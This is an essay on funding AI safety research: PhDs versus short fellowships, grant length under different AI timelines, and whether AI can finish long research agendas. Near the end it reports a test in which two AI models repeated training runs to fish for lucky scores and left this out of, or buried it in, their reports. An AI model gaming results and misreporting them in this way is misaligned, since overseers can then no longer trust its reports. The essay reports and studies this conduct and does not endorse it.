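The same post gives a good reason to do a PhD: students can develop *research taste*, the ability to come up with ideas and judge which are worth pursuing. They do this by having ideas and watching many fail. An engineer who carries out a manager's plan may become very good at experiments without getting this practice. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* makes a similar argument and adds that AI safety lacks people who can develop and lead new lines of research.

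It also describes a PhD as much more stable than a series of short grants for independent research, and about as free. A student has a supervisor, colleagues and some computing power, and can work for several years without having to apply for a renewal every few months. For people who need a visa, a multi-year position like this may also be the easiest way to stay in a country.

A five-year fellowship commits the funder for longer than it commits the student, who can quit if a better job appears or timelines suddenly shorten. Quitting may upset the supervisor and make them warier of the next safety-minded applicant. But a student can leave within a few weeks, whereas someone who decides to start a PhD has to wait for the next admissions round.

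One commenter on *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* wrote that a PhD is the easiest way for someone without one to get research funding. Universities and governments pay for most doctoral places, and a student who cares about AI safety may take a place that would otherwise go to someone working on something else. Small top-ups are attractive when a university already pays the student, because an AI safety funder could spend a few thousand dollars on computing, or replace the student's teaching income, for far less than a full fellowship would cost. Coefficient Giving considers applicants who already have funding if that funding restricts their research or requires them to teach.

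### Fit or timelines?

Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the best-known argument that timelines should have little influence on whether to do a PhD. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) starts from a public forecast on the website Metaculus, which had a median date for AGI of July 2027. Forecasters gave a 41 percent chance that AGI was more than six years away and a 9 percent chance that it had already arrived. If it had not, the chance of having more than six years left was 41/91, or 45 percent. Someone who delayed their career by six years would therefore need to become a little more than twice as useful to make up for it. Lawsen thought that differences in how well a particular PhD suits someone could easily be larger than that.

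In the simple model used earlier, a student has about a 31 percent chance of finishing a five-year PhD before AI arrives if the median timeline is three years, and about a 79 percent chance if it is 15. Including the nine months between applying and starting lowers these figures to 26 and 77 percent. The length of the degree makes a bigger difference. With the three-year median, the chance is 50 percent for a three-year PhD but only 20 percent for a seven-year one.

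PhD students can produce useful research before they graduate, so these figures alone don't settle whether to fund a PhD. Lawsen compares a PhD to an entry-level research job and gives the example of Collin Burns, who published a notable paper in his second year. Three Buterin fellows from the class of 2022 worked together on a 2023 paper about the limits of training AI with human feedback, a standard method for making models behave as people want.

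Suppose someone can either take a research job now or do a five-year PhD first. The table counts a year's work in the job as 1 and shows how much each year of work after the PhD must be worth for both choices to produce the same expected amount of research before AI arrives.

| Value of each year during the PhD | Value needed afterwards, three-year median | Value needed afterwards, 15-year median |
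|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.05 |

The calculation ignores retirement; including it would raise the last column slightly. A funder that thought both medians equally likely would need a value of only 1.2 in the middle row, because the slow case contains most of the years in which people can still do useful research. Giving the fast case three times as much weight as the slow case raises the figure to 1.3.

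It's hard for a PhD to double the value of someone's research when the alternative is five years in a good team, where people also learn, but much easier when the alternative is a year of unsuccessful job applications. Whether to fund a PhD therefore depends heavily on the student's other options, as well as on the supervisor.

Lawsen's conclusion holds up well for long timelines. If the median falls from 25 years to 20, the value needed in the middle row rises only from 1.07 to 1.09, and almost any difference in personal fit would outweigh that increase. With a median of three years, the value needed is 2.1. A commenter agreed that a change from 25 years to 20 would hardly matter but argued that the chance of AI within ten years could matter a lot.

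The commenter also thought the calculation understated the urgency, because AI safety was growing by perhaps 40 percent a year. By the commenter's estimate, a year of work in 2023 might be worth three to ten times as much as one a decade later. Lawsen replied that people who do a PhD mainly give up their most junior years of work. Experienced researchers may become more valuable as the field grows, since more newcomers will need direction.

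Both replies make sense, but they favour PhDs only for people likely to end up directing others. Another commenter suggested that shorter timelines should raise the standard of personal fit required for a PhD. For a funder, that would mean fewer fellowships, with preference for students who can start useful research in their first year. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argues in its *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a recent graduate has much less influence today than a senior official.

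### Training that takes months

Funders now support several faster ways into research. The best known is MATS, which places new researchers with experienced mentors. Its summer programme lasted 12 weeks, and about three-quarters of fellows usually continue for another 6 to 12 months (MATS, 2026). A fellow who stays on therefore gets 9 to 15 months of support, decided in two stages. The extension depends on mentors' endorsements and an anonymous review of the work from the first stage. MATS's *Autumn 2026* reports that about 80 percent of those who applied for the extension in recent cohorts received it.

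AI companies run their own fellowships. Anthropic planned its pilot for 10 to 15 people over six months. Its fellowships now last four months, and it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. OpenAI's first fellowships for outside safety research run from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026).

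| Programme | Length | Support | Deadline to start | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin PhD fellowship | 5 years | Tuition, $40,000 a year, $10,000 for research | About nine months or more | 17 fellows named; now paused |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, often plus 6 to 12 months | $19,200, housing and $24,000 of computing in winter 2027 | About 19 weeks | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field |
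| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | About $65,000 and $60,000 for computing | About three months | Over 65% published; over 35% joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | About 5 months | Paid | About 19 weeks | None yet |

The short programmes are not especially quick to join. MATS closed applications for its winter programme on 6 September, and the work starts on 19 January. Applicants go through a general application, tests and interviews with mentors, and the wait of more than four months is longer than the first stage of the fellowship. That is acceptable for a student who has classes in the meantime, but not for someone without an income.

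These fellowships are not always cheap, either. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the stipend at a little over $65,000 for four months. With computing, each fellow costs Anthropic about $125,000 before benefits and mentors' time, which is more than half of what Open Philanthropy committed to an average doctoral student. MATS costs less. Kidd (2024), one of its directors, asked donors for $35,000 for each additional participant in the summer of 2025. The stipend may not be what attracts people, as 30 percent of alumni in an earlier MATS survey said they would have taken part without one.

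The reported outcomes are impressive but hard to interpret. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants, so many of the people it chose would probably have done well anyway. It put about 63 applicants on a waiting list, and comparing their careers with those of applicants who narrowly received offers would give a much better estimate of the programme's effect. MATS has a survey of 123 alumni from 2025, but those who reply tend to be the successful ones. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The programme seems to help people get noticed at least as much as it teaches them research.

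People also disagree about which outcomes are good. Anthropic presents it as a success that 35 percent of fellows joined its staff. The Future of Life Institute thinks that moving from a Buterin fellowship to a company such as Anthropic does more harm than good. A funder that wants independent research should count how many grantees are still doing it a few years later, whatever the funder thinks of the companies.

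An analysis of selection data from MATS (2026) gives a better reason to start with something short. Across three cohorts, people's applications explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in how mentors later rated them. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but not how well they did in the program. This may be partly because everyone admitted had a strong application, so the differences between them were small. Even so, working with someone for 12 weeks must reveal a lot that an application doesn't.

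That finding is useful to anyone about to promise a student five years of funding. A funder could use a short fellowship as the first stage of selection, then offer doctoral support to the fellows who prove good at choosing questions. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends a similar sequence, suggesting that researchers who have just finished MATS and have no definite plans consider a PhD next. The fellowship would add a few months, but much of that time could fall between the university's application deadline and the start of the degree.

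### Did early support pay off faster than expected?

Kairos supports university groups and runs the research programme SPAR. When it started in 2024, it estimated that the most promising people in its programmes would take one to three years to start having an impact, so it considered moving much of its work away from early-career people. It now estimates five to nine months (Kairos, 2026), a change that may be important for funders with short timelines. Coefficient Giving has since given Kairos $50 million for two years.

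With a three-year median timeline, someone who needs two years before they can contribute has a 63 percent chance of starting before AI arrives, compared with 87 percent for someone who needs seven months. If Kairos is right, the case for supporting students is much stronger than it seemed, even for a funder that expects AI soon.

However, the new estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of people in SPAR and the top 30 percent in Kairos's programme for university organisers. Kairos says it's hard to define this group precisely. If its staff judge how promising people are partly by how quickly they move into full-time work, the estimate will be short almost by definition. Kairos also doesn't publish the data behind either estimate.

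There is firmer evidence that some people do get jobs. Kairos found about 80 former participants working full-time in AI safety, using an AI agent to search and then checking the results by hand. It believes its programmes were the main reason for many of these moves, based partly on surveys taken before and after the programmes. But it expects to accept well over 500 people in SPAR's current round alone, so even if these 80 found work very quickly, they may not be typical of participants.

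Kairos thinks the main cause is that people feel more urgency. Some have dropped out of university, some have left well-paid jobs, and some now campaign for politicians who care about AI safety. These people are starting sooner, but that doesn't show that five months of training can replace five years. A person who leaves a degree early may contribute more in 2027 and less in 2032, and which matters more depends on the timeline.

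### If few people train for long projects

In April, Kairos argued that AI safety now had a greater shortage of generalists, such as people who can run organisations, than of researchers. If so, fewer new PhDs may be sensible. But the field could still be short of people who can choose a difficult research question and stay with it for years.

Short fellowships provide less practice at choosing research questions. Anthropic's staff suggest project ideas, which fellows choose from and help to shape. This is an efficient way to produce a paper in four months, since fellows don't have to spend two of those months discovering that their question was a bad one. Doctoral students have time to choose a bad question and recover from it.

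The short programmes also need people with longer training. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. At that ratio, the supply of experienced researchers limits how many newcomers MATS can train. Some mentors learned in companies instead of universities, but that also took years. Professors almost always need a PhD, and they can train others for decades. The Future of Life Institute began supporting Zhijing Jin as a doctoral student in 2022. Jin is now an assistant professor in Toronto and has a research group working on AI safety.

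The new MATS Residency supports up to 30 researchers a year for 6 to 24 months, because some problems can take years of concentrated work (MATS, 2026). One track offers a two-year staff position as an alternative to a PhD. If the median timeline is three years, a resident has a 63 percent chance of completing two years before AI arrives, twice the chance of completing a five-year PhD. But the Residency is for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, so they must first have trained elsewhere.

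If funders stop supporting PhDs now, they may not notice the loss for years. A student who applies this winter would start in September 2027 and finish a five-year degree in 2032. If AI still hadn't transformed the economy by then, funders could not quickly hire the people they had failed to train. Supporting too many students is easier to correct, because students can leave when a more urgent job appears.

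At $226,000 each, 20 new students a year would cost about $4.5 million, only a quarter of 1 percent of what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026. The bigger drawback is losing the work those students might have done elsewhere in the next year or two. A funder could reduce that loss by letting fellows take a few months of paid leave to work at a company or nonprofit, and guaranteeing their doctoral funding if they return.

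## Which research can be attempted on which grants?

Doctoral students can recover from choosing a bad question, but a researcher on a six-month grant can spend all the money on one. How much this matters depends on the *research agenda*, the set of connected questions that a person or group pursues over time.

### What makes a grant too short

Four properties of a research agenda determine the shortest grant on which someone can sensibly pursue it. One is how many steps must be done in sequence before the work reaches a useful stopping point. A researcher who stops six steps into a ten-step proof may have nothing others can use, whereas completing six of ten separate experiments still yields six results.

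How soon a reviewer can see progress also matters. An experimenter can usually show a graph within weeks, but a theorist may spend a year replacing one definition with a better one. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject will struggle to distinguish this from no progress.

If the work needs more people, the applicant has to find and perhaps train them before the research can start. In *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant*, a software engineer with three and a half years' experience but almost no background in machine learning describes spending an entire five-month grant from the Long-Term Future Fund learning it. A team that needed this engineer for a six-month project would have had one month left after the training.

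Computing and equipment usually affect the size a grant needs to be more than its length, because researchers can rent computers by the hour. They affect the length when a group has to wait for access or wants to buy machines that it will use for years. The AI Security Institute spared Alignment Project grantees a separate wait by offering them computing from Amazon along with the money.

These properties give a rough rule for anyone who will need a renewal:

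shortest workable grant = time to hire and set up + time to the first result a reviewer can judge + time to apply again and get an answer

Steps that depend on each other lengthen the middle term. The table applies the rule to four examples. Its first two columns of months are guesses, and the third allows one month for writing and three for the decision, or six for an institute.

| Work | Hire and set up | First result to judge | Apply and wait | Shortest workable grant | If the funder decides in two weeks |
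|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating a published result | 0 | 1 | No renewal needed | 1 month | 1 month |
| One-year interpretability project | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 months | 8½ months |
| Mathematical theory of alignment | 0 | 18 | 4 | 22 months | 19½ months |
| New research institute | 12 | 6 | 7 | 25 months | 19½ months |

A faster decision helps the institute most, because large grants usually take longest to approve. It helps the theorist less, because most of the 22 months pass before there are results to judge. A reviewer who knows the mathematics might recognise progress after nine months instead of 18, which would shorten the minimum workable grant to 13 months. For theory, a funder may therefore gain more from finding a better reviewer than from deciding faster.

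### Six months, two years and five years

| Work | Six-month grant | Two-year grant | Five-year grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | More than enough for one result | A series of replications | A job checking important results as they appear |
| Interpretability project | A small study, or half of a larger one | The whole project, plus a test on newer models | Tools that other researchers can rely on |
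| Mathematical theory | One definition, conjecture or test | One or two dependent steps | A serious attempt at the whole theory |
| Research institute | A founder's salary while planning and recruiting | A first team and its first results | Stable staff and several projects |

Replications are the easiest to fund. BlueDot's rapid grants have paid for many of them, typically at a few hundred dollars each. If the work takes two weeks and the decision takes three months, the researcher spends almost 90 percent of the time waiting, so a fast decision matters far more than a long grant. The AI company Thinking Machines supports slightly larger projects through its *Safety Research Grants*, which provide access to models and support for up to six months. The company favours methods that other people can easily reproduce.

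Interpretability projects vary more in the resources they need. In its 2025 call for technical research, Coefficient Giving invited work on "toy models", small, simplified systems that one person can study cheaply. It also invited new model designs that would be easier to understand, but applicants had to build something at least as capable as Pythia, a family of openly available language models. That takes much more computing and probably a team.

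Six months can be enough for smaller projects. A grant record copied by Longterm Wiki (2026) shows that the Long-Term Future Fund gave Sviatoslav Chalnev a six-month stipend for interpretability research and open-source tools. A six-month grant would end halfway through a one-year project, while a two-year grant would cover the project and leave time to test whether the result holds for newer models.

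Five years of interpretability research carries a different risk, because the models keep changing. *You should delay engineering heavy research* reviews the papers its author, an AI safety researcher, worked on in 2024 and concludes that half were mistimed. One of those, on attacks that extract hidden instructions from a model, used models that had since gone out of date. A five-year grant for such work should leave the researcher free to change models and methods.

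For a mathematical theory, the number of renewals can matter as much as AI timelines. Suppose a theory needs five steps of a year each. With a three-year median timeline, someone on a five-year grant has a 31 percent chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. Someone on two-year grants needs two renewals, and if each has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of finishing falls to 20 percent. Six-month grants require nine renewals, which lowers it to 4 percent. A good researcher might have a 95 percent chance at each renewal, but nine renewals would still reduce the chance of finishing to 20 percent.

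A new institute has to recruit first. If that takes 12 months of a two-year grant, and the institute has to start its renewal application seven months before the end, it will have five months of research to show. That is workable if the funder mainly wants to know whether good people have joined, and part of the Resolution grant does depend on this. A five-year grant would give the institute 41 months. Coefficient Giving told applicants in 2025 that new organisations would face more checks and a higher standard than other applicants, so long grants were hardest to get for the work that most needs them.

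### How funders select before they pay

Funders influence research before they pay for it, because applicants use the criteria to decide what to propose. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) addresses timelines unusually directly, in two of its five criteria. Projects should be able to make "meaningful progress" in the short time that may remain before AGI, and Foresight prioritizes those with concrete milestones within one to three years. It may pay for large multi-year projects in stages, with each payment dependent on meeting the previous milestones, and it asks for progress reports twice a year.

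Foresight's criterion is meaningful progress within three years, so a project that will take longer to finish can meet it if the applicant can name a worthwhile result they expect by then. Foresight's subjects include brain-computer interfaces and simplified emulations of the brain, which few people would expect to finish quickly. Experimenters can normally name such a result, but a theorist who doesn't yet know which definition will work may have to invent a milestone or apply elsewhere.

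Foresight also wants high-risk projects, which are hard to combine with reliable milestones. If an applicant is certain to reach a milestone, reaching it is little evidence that a risky idea works. A better milestone would be a test that the idea could fail.

Foresight says it excludes general alignment research because many other funders already work on alignment and it wants to concentrate on approaches they neglect. The exclusion is therefore not good evidence that short timelines have turned funders against theory.

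Coefficient Giving showed a similar preference in its 2025 call, though it didn't mention a deadline. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and warned of a high bar for three: new model designs, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Work in the last two may take a long time to produce anything a reviewer can judge. But Coefficient Giving said its list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew, which may explain the choice better than timelines do. Its favourites also included one quite theoretical area, estimating how often a model will misbehave in ways too rare for ordinary testing to find.

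The Alignment Project funded theoretical work, although its criteria could seem to exclude it. They asked for "clear, tangible outputs" and for goals that were realistic within the proposed timetable. The three projects that the AI Security Institute chose to describe when it announced the awards all have a large theoretical part.

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris lead one of them, which applies *mechanism design*, the study of how rules and incentives affect behaviour, to the control of AI systems. One of their questions is whether developers could influence an AI's behaviour by deciding what it remembers and forgets. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. The third project, from the nonprofit LawZero,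 is an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

These projects may take many years, but part of each can be done on a short grant. Silverstein and Ganguli already have a method and will test it on larger models, so they will have results even if they never manage to steer training towards safer models. The institute chose its three examples to show the range of the 60 projects, so we can't tell from them how much of the money went to theory.

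Bergemann, Morris, Silverstein and Ganguli have university posts, so they can continue their work after a grant ends, unlike an independent theorist. If professors produce good theory on short grants, a funder should therefore be careful about offering the same terms to everyone.

### Have grant terms changed anyone's agenda?

First-hand accounts of how grant length affects researchers' choice of questions are scarce, and none clearly shows a researcher dropping or splitting a long agenda because a grant was too short. If short grants do push researchers towards easier questions, some researchers ought to have described it.

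*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. The author had funding for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, then applied for more, and eventually left the field. The post calls funding the main requirement for independent research because it makes everything else possible. But the author also says that other people treated them well and that nobody else should have acted differently. The account shows how much an independent researcher depends on the next grant, though not that a longer first grant would have led to a different result.

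*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) is by a member of the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Agent foundations* is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and act on them. The institute closed the team because of a change in strategy, not because of grant terms. The author still spent much of their research time in the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the closure, and then on grant applications and job hunting. A research agenda can lose several months this way even if it survives the loss of its funder.

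John Wentworth is a good counterexample. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he wrote that he set his own research agenda and would earn about $90,000 that year. Each application took him about a day, and decisions typically took about a month. Even two applications a year would therefore take only about two days of his time.

Wentworth's work may also show how a long agenda can fit a short grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grant report (2021) lists $35,000 for him to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds will tend to learn the same concepts because of how the world is organised. The hypothesis is one testable claim from a much larger theory. Wentworth might have tested it next anyway, so the grant doesn't prove that he changed his plans to suit the funder. He also had a record that persuaded funders to keep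 supporting him, which most applicants lack.

Some researchers change their plans because of AI progress. *You should delay engineering heavy research* describes its author's resolution, at the start of 2025, not to begin a larger project without a clear reason for doing it now. The post suggests assuming that the time needed for coding halves every year. Under that assumption, a project that needs six months of thinking and 12 of coding would take 18 months if started today, but nine if started in two years.

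With a three-year median timeline, waiting lowers the chance of finishing before AI arrives from 71 to 53 percent. It also halves the labour, so each month of work produces about 50 percent more expected value. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the researcher has something equally useful to do for two years. One commenter liked the idea of saving effort for a final sprint but worried about misjudging the moment and starting too late.

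The lack of clear accounts is weak evidence that grant terms don't matter. A researcher who expects only six months of funding may never write down the five-year proposal, and people who left the field have little reason to explain why. Funders could find out by adding a question to their application forms asking what applicants would work on if their pay were guaranteed for three years. If most people describe the project they are already applying to do, longer grants would mainly provide security. The survey of professors described earlier suggests the average change would be small, but it did not include independent researchers.

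### Could AI finish the long agendas?

A long research agenda may be worth starting even if it has little chance of being finished in time. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that AI systems may take over the unfinished work. People can direct an AI towards a line of research only if they understand that research well enough to describe it. Otherwise they have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what matters. Nesov thinks this particularly favours agent foundations, which might take people decades, over work such as AI control that could be useful soon.

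Nikola Jurkovic objected that an unfinished agenda helps only if somebody assigns AI to it. An AI company's systems probably won't pursue an agenda its leaders don't believe in, so Jurkovic argued that researchers should spend more effort on convincing people. Wentworth disagreed, because outsiders can direct publicly available models themselves. Thane Ruthenis answered that companies may stop selling access to their best models, and that being 90 days behind could matter a great deal if progress becomes very fast.

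Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, thought short timelines probably make long-term research ten times less useful. People who do theory now can't spend that time monitoring today's systems or working on policy. They might also pass on a mistaken theory, which an AI would then develop further. He suggested that the argument for long-term research may appeal to theorists partly because it supports continuing the work they already do.

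With a three-year median, a five-year theory has a 31 percent chance of being finished in time. If we apply that factor of ten and value an unfinished theory at a tenth of a finished one, the expected value rises from 31 to 38 percent of the finished theory's value. If the unfinished theory is worth half as much, the expected value is 66 percent. Assuming half is generous to Nesov, because work that stops after three months would hardly be worth half of a complete theory. The value of an unfinished agenda depends on what AI can do with it, and there is now some evidence about that.

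The best evidence for Nesov's view comes from mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an internal model solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to the news site Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made progress on about one in 11, including problems that people had stated clearly but not solved. If theorists could state alignment problems as clearly, AI might solve some of those too.

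AI also does a growing share of everyday research work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) measured this, and *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports the main figures. When given tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the increase may come from researchers choosing tasks better suited to the agents.

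Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that AI had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

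*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that was closer to a complete research project. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a language model, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip. It compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method slowed down training, and after allowing for this, it achieved 15 percent of the improvement from the published method. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

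Both models then inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described this in its own notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol did not mention the repeated runs in its report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Epoch's staff had to check everything. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still failed to match it, so knowing the right idea was not enough. These results are a reason for caution about leaving an AI with a promising idea and a few pages of notes.

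*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a second test, in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This test and Epoch's are both small, and the models are improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

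The contrast between mathematics and open-ended research fits a wider pattern. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that discoveries have sped up in mathematics and in the search for security flaws, but that the public record shows no appreciable acceleration in the search for more efficient algorithms. METR found this puzzling. Other researchers had reported in January 2026 that a simple model, at trivial cost, beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, and AI companies had often announced efficiency gains found with their own AI tools.

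Alignment theory often lacks both a clear goal and a quick way to check an answer. A mathematician can ask an AI whether a conjecture is true, and a computer can check the proof if it is formal enough. But proving that an AI system will not deceive its users first requires a definition of deception that covers the cases people care about. An AI might correctly prove a theorem based on a bad definition.

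### Stating the problems and judging the answers

Funders could give short grants to people who already know a subject to turn their research agendas into problems that AI can work on. In six months, such a person might write down a definition, a few conjectures and a way to test a proposed answer. A funder could support many of these projects quickly, compare the results and pay for more AI work on the best ones. If AI may soon do most of the later steps, preparing problems for it now is a good use of time.

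A commenter on Nesov's post similarly concluded that if AI help is coming soon, the most valuable work now is to find ways to verify an approach and to learn whether it can work at all. Both can sometimes be short projects. Testing one claim from Wentworth's theory is an example of the second.

People will also have to judge the answers. The day after its October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A mathematician who took two working days to check each of the 722 manuscripts would need more than six years. Many of the proofs came in a form that a computer can check, which reduces this work considerably, but somebody still has to confirm that each formal statement means what the authors intended. In alignment, a slightly wrong statement could give people confidence in an unsafe system.

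Choosing the goal may be the last task that people hand over to AI. In an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Zhang reports from a podcast that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, thinks people will still have to define what they want even if AI does all the technical work.

The research taste that these judgements require takes years to develop. If funders pay only for short, well-specified projects, they rely on experts whom someone else trained and supports. Agent foundations has few such experts, and the current supply may not last, since one of the field's main employers closed its team in 2024.

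The plan also changes what theory costs. Theorists have traditionally needed little more than a salary, but OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, a $100,000 grant would cover 42 days of AI use, with nothing left for salary. Few theorists would need that much, but a five-year grant that covers only a salary could leave someone with well-stated problems and no money to run AI on them. Funders could set the salary for several years and decide on the computing budget every few months, as prices and models change.

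Present evidence supports longer grants to people who can judge AI's answers more strongly than it supports short grants alone. AI is already good at many precisely stated problems, but the tests by Epoch and others show that it still needs experts to catch bad results. A theorist with two years of funding could write the first problem statements within six months, try them on the best available models, and spend the rest of the grant checking and correcting the results. If AI learns to do the checking as well, the theorist can move to another question, provided the funder has not tied the money to the original plan.
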